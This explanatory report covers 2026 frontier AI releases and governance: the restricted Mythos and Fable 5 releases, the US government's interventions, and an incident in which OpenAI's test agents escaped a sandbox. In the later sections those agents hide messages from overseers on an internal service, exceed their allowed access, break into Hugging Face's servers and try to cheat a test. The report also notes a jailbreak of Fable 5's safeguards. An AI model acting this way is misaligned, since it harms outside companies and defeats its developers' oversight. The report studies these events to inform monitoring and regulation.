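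Security staff outside Project Glasswing also lacked access to the model's full abilities. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but only about 200 organisations had been offered them. It planned a programme through which others could apply, but Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reported no clear timeline. OpenAI similarly reserved its least restricted cyber access for vetted users.

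### What the delay did for defenders

The restricted period was most useful to large organisations that could fix their own software. The roughly 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious.

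Open-source software, which many companies rely on and volunteers often maintain, benefited much less. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects itself. The table, drawn from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), shows what had happened by 22 May to the flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical in severity.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Suspected by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
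| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Some of the 530 reports describe flaws that maintainers had asked to receive unchecked. If the rest of the scan's findings were confirmed as serious at the same rate, the scan had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws, and maintainers had patched about 2 percent of them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, reports a similarly low patch rate for flaws of all severities, with 97 confirmed patches for 1,596 reports.

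Anthropic expected many more patches because the usual 90 days before it would publish a flaw had not yet passed. Some fixes also go unannounced, so the count of patches was probably too low. But the main obstacle to patching was human labour. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, so a maintainer fixing them one at a time would have finished four during the nine-week restriction. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

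A patch also protects only those who install it, and attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw and exploit it on systems that haven't been updated. For this reason, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, warn in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* that flaws that are public but not yet patched everywhere may be more dangerous than unknown ones. Axios reported that in one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos wrote an exploit for an already disclosed Windows flaw in 31 minutes. Two months was enough time for defenders to find far more flaws than they could fix.

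### Rivals' progress and unauthorised access

A head start for defenders lasts only until attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. By May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed AISI's first network simulation in three of ten attempts, the same result as the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested.

Mythos Preview, the version that partners received in April, was stronger. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about 15 cybersecurity tests into a single index. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend and that GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. The estimate for Mythos Preview is rough, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many competitors would have comparable models within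 six to 12 months.

If these estimates were right, Anthropic ended the restriction while it still had a lead. Its case for general release depended on the safeguards, because it could not have justified a release without them by arguing that everyone already had such a model.

On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the restricted model without Anthropic's approval on the day it was announced. One of them worked for an outside contractor to Anthropic. The group guessed the model's location from details of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from Mercor, a supplier of AI training services. Two days later, Fortune (2026) wrote that the group reportedly still had access but had not used it for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating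 a report of access through a supplier's systems.

No harm is known to have followed, but vetting 50 partners offers little protection if a supplier's employee can give others access. A criminal group might have done the same and kept quiet about it. The intruders used the model on servers and did not obtain its weights, so Anthropic could still cut them off once it identified them.

### Better safeguards or commercial pressure

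Anthropic attributes the June release to its safeguards. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at the company, told Fortune that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*).

The dates make this explanation harder to accept. On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for such models. On 2 June it said it had yet to develop those safeguards. On 9 June it launched Fable 5 and called the safeguards robust enough for a general release.

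Anthropic had started work on the safeguards before the final week, which was too short to build and test such a system. In the month before launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem by moving staff from other teams. Government and private testers had also been attacking the safeguards for weeks. The statement of 2 June may have reflected unfinished testing. Anthropic also wrote that day that it was hard to make safeguards both strong and precise, and the ones it released a week later were strong but imprecise. It explained at launch that its priority was to release the model safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards".

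One possible reason Anthropic was in a hurry is that it wanted to sell shares to the public. Nolan notes that the launch came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed for a stock-market listing. A confidential filing lets a company begin the regulator's review before it publishes its accounts. Investors would care about revenue, and Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text). Competitors were also catching up, so each month of delay left Anthropic less time to sell something they lacked.

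There is no direct evidence that the listing determined the date. Anthropic could have planned the listing and finished its safeguards in the same month by coincidence, and it had said from the start that it hoped to release models of this class widely. Some of its choices also went against its short-term commercial interest. It blocked most biology work, annoyed paying programmers and imposed a data policy that it admitted had "real costs" with customers.

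The most plausible account is that Anthropic would not have released the model without much better safeguards, but that commercial pressure led it to accept crude ones instead of waiting for precise ones. The evidence does not allow more certainty, because Anthropic never published the standard the safeguards had to meet. If it had published that standard in April, outsiders could have checked whether the safeguards met it in June or whether the company had lowered it.

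### The charge of exaggeration

Some critics thought the restriction was a sales technique. The security expert Bruce Schneier called Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*. He said it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic expected people to trust it without details. OpenAI had faced the same suspicion when it withheld GPT-2.

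Anthropic gained publicity. *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, refers to "months of headlines" before the general release. But a company can benefit from a true warning, so the important question is whether the model was as dangerous as Anthropic claimed.

Schneier has a reasonable case about finding flaws. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools. AISLE, a security start-up, reported that some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it unaided in a large program.

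Epoch AI also found that 21 major organisations recorded 142 percent more serious flaws in April than their 2025 level, and 262 percent more in May. The increase could reflect a better model or just more searching, since Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million in free use. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered.

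The evidence is much stronger on building exploits, the ability that had worried Anthropic most. Epoch AI's index and AISI's simulations both showed a clear advance. According to Epoch AI, people who saw little difference from GPT-5.5 were often looking at results from an early version of Mythos Preview, or from tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details, because describing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. As a partial substitute, it published cryptographic hashes of some of its unpublished findings. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and even a small change to the document changes the code. When Anthropic publishes one of these findings, anyone can compute its hash and confirm that the company already had the document in April. Outside contractors had also reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave exactly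 the same severity rating as the model in 89 percent of cases. These measures make it unlikely that Anthropic invented the findings, but they do not show how Mythos Preview compares with rival models.

### Suspension after three days

The first general release of Fable 5 lasted from Tuesday to Friday. On 12 June the US government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models.

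The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and demonstrate an exploit for one of them. Anthropic gave other models the same tasks and found that several less capable ones could identify the flaws. Every model it tested could produce the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. Anthropic concluded that the researchers had gained access only to abilities blocked as a safety margin, not to the dangerous ones.

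Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that if every developer had to recall models over such a narrow jailbreak, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It also argued that its safeguards made the risks of Fable 5 comparable to those of models already on the market. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it was right to consider whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything they could not already get elsewhere.

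Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to score jailbreaks. Under the draft, a jailbreak's score depends on how much ability it unlocks beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could discover it. Until then, developers had no agreed standard for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first, and governments had none for deciding when a jailbreak justified withdrawing a model.

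## GPT-5.6: the US government asks for a slower release

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-5.6 in late June 2026, two weeks after the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to switch off Fable 5. White House officials asked OpenAI to start with a small group of customers the government had approved. OpenAI did so on 26 June and opened the model to the public on 9 July. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

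### What officials asked for and what OpenAI did

The request came from two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy. A source told Axios that they intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, telling staff on 24 June that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". That day he also discussed the model with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, who wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved it.

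About 20 companies got access at first. The limit applied to all three versions of the model, including the two cheaper, less powerful ones. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and knew it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected them to approve customers one by one.

OpenAI's own policy did not call for this restriction. The company judged that Sol, the strongest version, was below its Critical level for cyberattacks and better at helping people find and fix flaws than at reliably carrying out complete attacks. The Preparedness Framework allows general release of models below Critical once the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI thought they were. It accepted the limited preview as the quickest way to a broad release, but wrote that such a process should not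 become "the long-term default".

During the preview, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source said the administration had given OpenAI permission to go ahead. A White House official disputed this in a statement to Axios' *Scoop* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted." The official said companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

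### A request with no legal force

The official was right about the law. On 2 June President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, whom officials and the developer would choose together. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, using a classified test of their cyber abilities.

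The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence or preclearance for new models. Tech Policy Press points out that this rules out an "FDA for AI", like the agency that approves medicines. Some officials had earlier compared the planned system to one. The request to OpenAI resembled the planned framework, but officials made it more than a month before the framework was due.

OpenAI could therefore have refused, but refusing would have been risky. Less than two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had shown that it could take a rival's models off the market in an evening. Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, calls the system "soft compliance" and thinks companies cannot really refuse once the White House sees a national security risk. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports her view.

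The table compares the request with OpenAI's own threshold and with the binding order to Anthropic.

| | OpenAI's own threshold | The request about GPT-5.6 | The order to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the evidence | OpenAI's staff and leaders; the public sees findings at release | OpenAI and government testers | Commerce officials; their letter gave Anthropic no details of the concern |
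| What standard applies | Published descriptions of High and Critical ability | No published standard | National security, with no published technical test |
| Who can appeal | OpenAI's board can reverse the decision | No formal route, though OpenAI could refuse | Anthropic could apply for a licence; a customer sued |
| What ends the restriction | Safeguards that OpenAI considers sufficient | In practice, officials' satisfaction after more tests | A decision by the Commerce Department |

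OpenAI's threshold is the easiest of the three for outsiders to check, but OpenAI judges its own models against it. Government testers are independent of the company, but without a published standard, outsiders can't tell how demanding a test GPT-5.6 passed.

### Government testing before release

Developers give governments early access to their models by agreement. Google, Microsoft and other companies had agreed in May to let the US government examine their models for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. Britain's AISI does similar work, and it needs a developer's consent to test an unreleased model because the government set it up in 2023 as a research body, not a regulator.

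Anthropic says the US government and AISI both helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but the Commerce Department still ordered a recall based on a single report from another company. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one. A developer could therefore cooperate with one part of the government and still face a sudden ban from another.

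The framework was supposed to make the process more predictable. In early August the White House said it was finished but would not disclose its contents, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. On 4 August officials showed it to more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. People at the meeting said that for now it did not cover models with openly released weights, which are the hardest releases to undo. Five Democratic senators had asked the White House what criteria it used to assess models, but CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

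### What the law allows

No US federal law gives an agency general power to approve or block AI models. The Commerce Department instead used export controls, which usually cover goods, software and technical information that leave the country. It sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export. The department regularly uses such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

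Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, although the letter restricted foreigners from every country.

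The main legal doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. A user in Canada who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer, not the model's weights or code. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests the department may not already have that power.

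The government could reply that foreign users can extract a model's abilities through distillation. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that giving a foreigner in the United States a runnable copy of ordinary software does not count as an export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The essay concludes that the order's legal basis appears "novel and uncertain". On 23 June, a customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Even if the courts accepted the department's theory, it would apply only to foreign users, not to the Americans who also lost access.

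State law offers little more. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The state can seek fines, but the act has no procedure for blocking a release.

The European Union has a clearer power under Article 93 of its AI Act, which lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A provider that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act does not require approval before a model goes on sale, and the Commission's power covers only the European market. The Act set enforcement to begin on 2 August 2026, more than three weeks after GPT-5.6's general release.

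### Two bills in Congress

After the June order, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The government would have to prove this in court.

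Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and test developers' models periodically. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

The government probably could not have used this power against either model in June. OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 below its Critical level, and Anthropic had shown that weaker models could reproduce what the jailbreak of Fable 5 revealed. The word "imminent" would also exclude some much greater dangers. In the earlier invented example, a model past a biological threshold created a 1-in-200 chance of an attack causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $5 billion, five times the draft's limit, but a court might not call such an unlikely attack imminent when there is no known attacker. The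 draft puts the burden of proof on the government, whereas Anthropic's policy of 2024 and 2025 had put it on the company that wanted to release the model.

Congress already had a bipartisan proposal, the FRONTIER Act, from House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls Anthropic's draft "much weaker" than that bill. He says the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now, and that passing it could prevent stronger regulation later. Whether it would be harder depends partly on the courts. If they upheld the use of export controls, the draft would reduce the government's power by limiting it to imminent risks. But even the draft's narrow test would give the government a new power if the courts rejected that use.

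Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the company drafted the text because policymakers wanted to see its proposals as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what is in it. Lawmakers are likely to treat such a draft as a starting point and negotiate down from there, so leaving out stronger measures makes them less likely to become law, even if Anthropic supports them.

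The draft would also have overridden some state AI laws. As recently as August, Anthropic had opposed overriding state laws unless the federal replacement was at least as strong. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite that part of the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### Should someone outside the company decide?

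An outside regulator can stop every developer at once, which no company can do by making a promise. In the two-developer example used earlier for Anthropic's policy, a joint pause kept the risk of catastrophe at 1 percent, but a rival that wanted to catch up would proceed whatever the other company promised. A regulator with power over both could impose the joint pause, and it would not lose revenue when a launch was delayed. It could also inspect both companies' models, so neither would have to guess what the other was doing.

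The events of June and July fell well short of this. Fable 5 was off the market for 19 days and returned on 1 July, while OpenAI was limited to approved customers for another eight days. American officials also have no control over Chinese developers, whose open models were becoming more capable. Officials face pressures of their own too, because Trump's order calls for rapid deployment of the best and most secure technology and directs agencies to help public bodies obtain the new models. The government is therefore judging the release of models it is likely to use.

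Officials with wide discretion over releases can also favour some companies over others. The Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and some observers suspected that the June order was part of the same dispute. The request to OpenAI two weeks later weakens that suspicion, but it gave officials another way to show favouritism, because they were deciding which companies got a powerful new tool before their competitors. No evidence has emerged that they abused this power, but outsiders would find it hard to tell because the threshold is classified and the framework is unpublished. Some secrecy is reasonable, since detailed cyber tests could help attackers, but the government could publish the general standard and its reasons without the tests.

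OpenAI objected mainly that the process kept its best tools from people who defend computer systems. In this case the delay probably did little harm. During Project Glasswing a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, so a 13-day wait set a maintainer working alone back by about one fix. The same wait before every release would do more harm, especially if attackers already had a comparable model.

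A law could meet many of these objections by setting a public standard, a deadline for the government's decision and a right of appeal. On 29 September, the administration instead announced a second executive order and an accord with the industry, and the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

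## The Hugging Face incident: harm from a model that had not been released

In June 2026 the US government intervened over models that were on sale or about to be. The next month, several models escaped an isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the intrusion to an internal-only research model, which OpenAI never planned to release. The model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on general sale the same week.

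### What happened

The test consisted of difficult hacking tasks in which a model had to retrieve a piece of hidden text. Many copies of the model worked on separate tasks as agents, programs that take a series of actions on their own. They were supposed to have no internet access, but they found flaws in an internal service for installing software and used the service to leave each other messages and reach the internet.

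| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a first message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
| 4–8 July | Agents overload the service and it fails; staff rebuild it, which erases the messages; agents set up a new message board |
| 10–12 July | Agents find exposed Hugging Face login details online and break into its servers |
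| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and connect its models to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, obtained some private data and acquired login details for the company's messaging platform. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol joined in and posted private test data in a public dataset. The agents also broke into an application on Modal, a cloud platform, and took control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data and its products were unaffected. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). When the company disclosed the attack, it knew AI agents were responsible but not which model they ran on.

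The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most agents already had the hidden text, but they had read the test's public code and concluded that the text alone would not be enough to pass. In OpenAI's version of the test it was enough, so the break-in gained them nothing. Some agents wrote that the activity was wrong and took no part. Another hesitated to attack an outside company, then continued when a second agent posted "GO".

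Hugging Face published a 23-page report in late July. Fortune (2026) reported that security researchers and executives put heavy pressure on OpenAI to publish its own findings. OpenAI did so on 26 August, the same day METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published an independent investigation.

### Why no monitor was running

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company focused them on models its staff used and on large training runs. The company considered these the riskiest activities because they could combine capable models with tools, sensitive systems and network access. It did not monitor every test in which a model used tools, and it did not monitor this one.

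*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports a simpler reason from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who said the company had underestimated what the model could do. But the test was meant to find out what the model could do. A developer that bases its precautions on the result it expects will have too few whenever the model is more capable than expected. It would be safer to assume the model is highly capable until the test is over.

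OpenAI had also reduced the model's safeguards to measure its full ability in the test. It later found that running the model with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce its tendency to attack computer infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The unreleased model therefore had fewer protections than a released one.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be generous, because the company had used lessons from the incident to improve its detection of this kind of behaviour. An alert is also useful only if it reaches someone who understands it. One team had seen warning signs in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or grasp what it meant. They had the service repaired, and the tests resumed. OpenAI's investigation began 68 days after the first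 message.

### Why a check at release came too late

Blocking a model's release cannot prevent harm the model causes before then. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework left the main check on a High model until deployment, and the security controls it required during development did not stop the agents.

A model that OpenAI never planned to deploy would never have reached the main check. Keeping a dangerous model inside the company is therefore not a sufficient safeguard, and it can exempt the model from the most thorough review.

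### The gates OpenAI has added

In November 2026 OpenAI described separate protections for research, internal use and release. A model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before it moves to the next stage. The table draws on a detailed summary by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections | Checks before this stage |
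|---|---|---|---|
| Research | A closed environment without internet access | Containment and monitoring | Continuous tests of the containment, not tied to one model |
| Internal use | The internet, staff messages, source code and company infrastructure | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring | Tests of alignment and of how easily staff can monitor the model |
| Release | Customers' tasks and systems | Alignment, classifiers and investigation of suspicious users | More safety tests and automated attacks; outside testing of the most capable models |

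OpenAI relies on containment during research because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. It puts three barriers around a model: a sandbox, a virtual machine that separates the work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of its strongest models keep trying to break through them. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, the system stops the work automatically.

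OpenAI regards the move to internal use as a major change in risk. Before that move, its tests include replaying records of past coding work by staff to see how the new model behaves. When employees then use the model, they are subject to the same classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons as the public. By default, a separate program also reviews risky actions by coding agents. OpenAI monitors every use of a frontier model at this stage, especially for attempts to send confidential data outside the company.

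These gates would have applied to the model that attacked Hugging Face, at least during research. But OpenAI's staff still run the reviews. The Safety Advisory Group may examine a decision at any stage, and a board committee oversees the process. The company says it will stop training or withhold a model if the evidence is insufficient. In September OpenAI called full safety cases for training an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

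The company has also changed how it discloses failures. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. In one published case, a model in training got past the access controls of a government statistics website.

### How quickly OpenAI can stop a model, and at what cost

OpenAI set three time limits for serious misbehaviour.

- **Alert:** OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system picking up concerning activity.
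- **Decision:** For the most severe alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.
- **Stop:** Once they decide to intervene, a central system halts the model's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that this system covers all research use of models, and also stops their output if it fails itself.

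If everything works, a dangerous run ends about an hour after the monitors detect it. On 20 September, an agent in training exploited a fault in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the run. It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

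The human decision was the slow part, and a faster off switch would not speed it up. OpenAI wants the system to eventually shut down severe cases automatically, but false alarms make this difficult. If OpenAI ran 10,000 workloads a day and the monitors wrongly flagged one in 1,000 (both invented figures), automatic shutdown would interrupt ten harmless workloads a day.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing used by the monitored models. Constantin calls this "a fifth of the machine", but the figure applies only to those models. If they used half of OpenAI's computing, monitoring would add about 10 percent to the total. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI has not disclosed what share of its computing it monitors, and that the company says it will not pass the cost on to customers.

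### What Anthropic's policy requires for internal models

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy relies mainly on disclosure for internal models. The company's regular Risk Reports cover the riskiest of these models, and if it finds that one poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Staff can use the model during those 30 days.

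These deadlines are too long to prevent an incident like OpenAI's. The agents set up their second message board on 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's servers three days later. Publication might still help outsiders judge whether Anthropic is taking too much risk, and expecting to publish might make the company more careful.

The 30-day period also starts only when Anthropic recognises the higher risk. A company that followed Anthropic's policy but underestimated its model, as OpenAI did, would not know it had anything to publish. The 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview before internal use was a more direct precaution, though it missed the model's most worrying behaviour.

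### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, deals with internal use most directly. New York's RAISE Act is similar, and the European Union has a voluntary code of practice that helps companies comply with its AI Act.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | Due in January 2027 | Published July 2025 |
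| Main threshold | More than 10²⁶ training operations; the strictest duties also require annual revenue above $500 million | Similar to California's | More than 10²⁵ training operations, at which the AI Act presumes "systemic risk" |
| Duties before or without release | Publish how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use; send the state summaries of its assessments, normally every three months | Publish and follow a safety framework | Assess risks and protect the model throughout its life |
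| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | From 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |

None of the three requires a developer to get permission before its staff use a model. California's law does require large developers to address the risk that a model will evade oversight during internal use, which is close to what happened at OpenAI. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers, and employees may be the only people who know how a company uses an unreleased model.

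It is less clear whether California's reporting deadline covers an incident like this one. The law counts a loss of control as a "critical safety incident" if it causes death or injury, but nobody was hurt. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue over whether using a hidden message board is deception. The deadline made little practical difference here because OpenAI publicly disclosed its role within two days of the alert, but a more secretive company could exploit the doubt.

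The EU's AI Act has a different gap. Its duties for general-purpose models mostly depend on a company placing a model on the European market, and it largely excludes models that a company uses only for its own internal processes. A developer that signs the code promises to consider a model's whole life, but the Act may not cover a model that never leaves the company.

All these thresholds use computing power because regulators can define and check it easily. But computing power is a rough guide to danger, since better methods can produce a more capable model with the same amount. OpenAI notes that its Preparedness Framework, unlike the framework it wrote to comply with these laws, does not depend on such thresholds.

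OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* cites the incident as evidence that the whole industry needs stronger standards, and says governments should require developers to secure the systems they control. It proposes similar duties for companies that host models or build products on them.

### Research on governing internal use

METR pointed out this weakness in January 2025, more than a year before the incident. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that testing a model shortly before release is too late, because the developer may already have used it internally or had it stolen. METR recommended earlier testing and more openness about the models that companies keep internal.

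*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (April 2025) is about companies that use AI agents to automate much of their research. The paper recommends that developers keep a thorough understanding of how they train and test their systems even after automating the work. It also recommends that they use tools to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting an unauthorised training run, and that they promptly tell governments about any potentially catastrophic risk.

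The incident supports the advice on detecting misuse. Agents on separate tasks pooled their computing power through the message board, and OpenAI's staff noticed the resulting outage before they understood its cause. But a tool that detected only large unauthorised jobs might have missed the pooling, because each agent was running inside a test that OpenAI had approved, so developers also need to monitor what agents do with the resources they are allowed to use.

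Also in April 2025, Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, published *AI Behind Closed Doors*. They warned that a company could automate its own research and either lose control of its models or gain a great deal of power before anyone outside noticed. Their proposals include rules on which staff and systems may use a model, and for what. These rules limit the damage a malicious employee or a misaligned model can do, but outsiders cannot check whether a company follows them unless it discloses how it uses its models.

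### Do strict internal gates slow safety research?

Strict gates can delay safety researchers, who need access to the most capable models to study misbehaviour, build monitors and test containment. The test that led to the incident was itself safety work, because OpenAI runs such tests, with reduced safeguards, to decide which protections a model needs.

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models in research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then examined each workload separately. In mid-August, a significant number of workloads for Astra, its next major model, were still paused.

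Internal use can also reveal dangers that earlier tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published a day before the company admitted its role in the breach, describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's tests had not captured. The company paused access, used the failures to design new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. If OpenAI had kept the model from all staff until the tests looked perfect, it might not have discovered the problems until customers had access.

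This is a good argument for letting some staff use a model early, but not without monitoring. OpenAI learned from the long-task model while access was limited, and could pause it when something went wrong. A developer can also choose which work resumes first. After the incident, OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment research when it moved work into its new, more secure environments.

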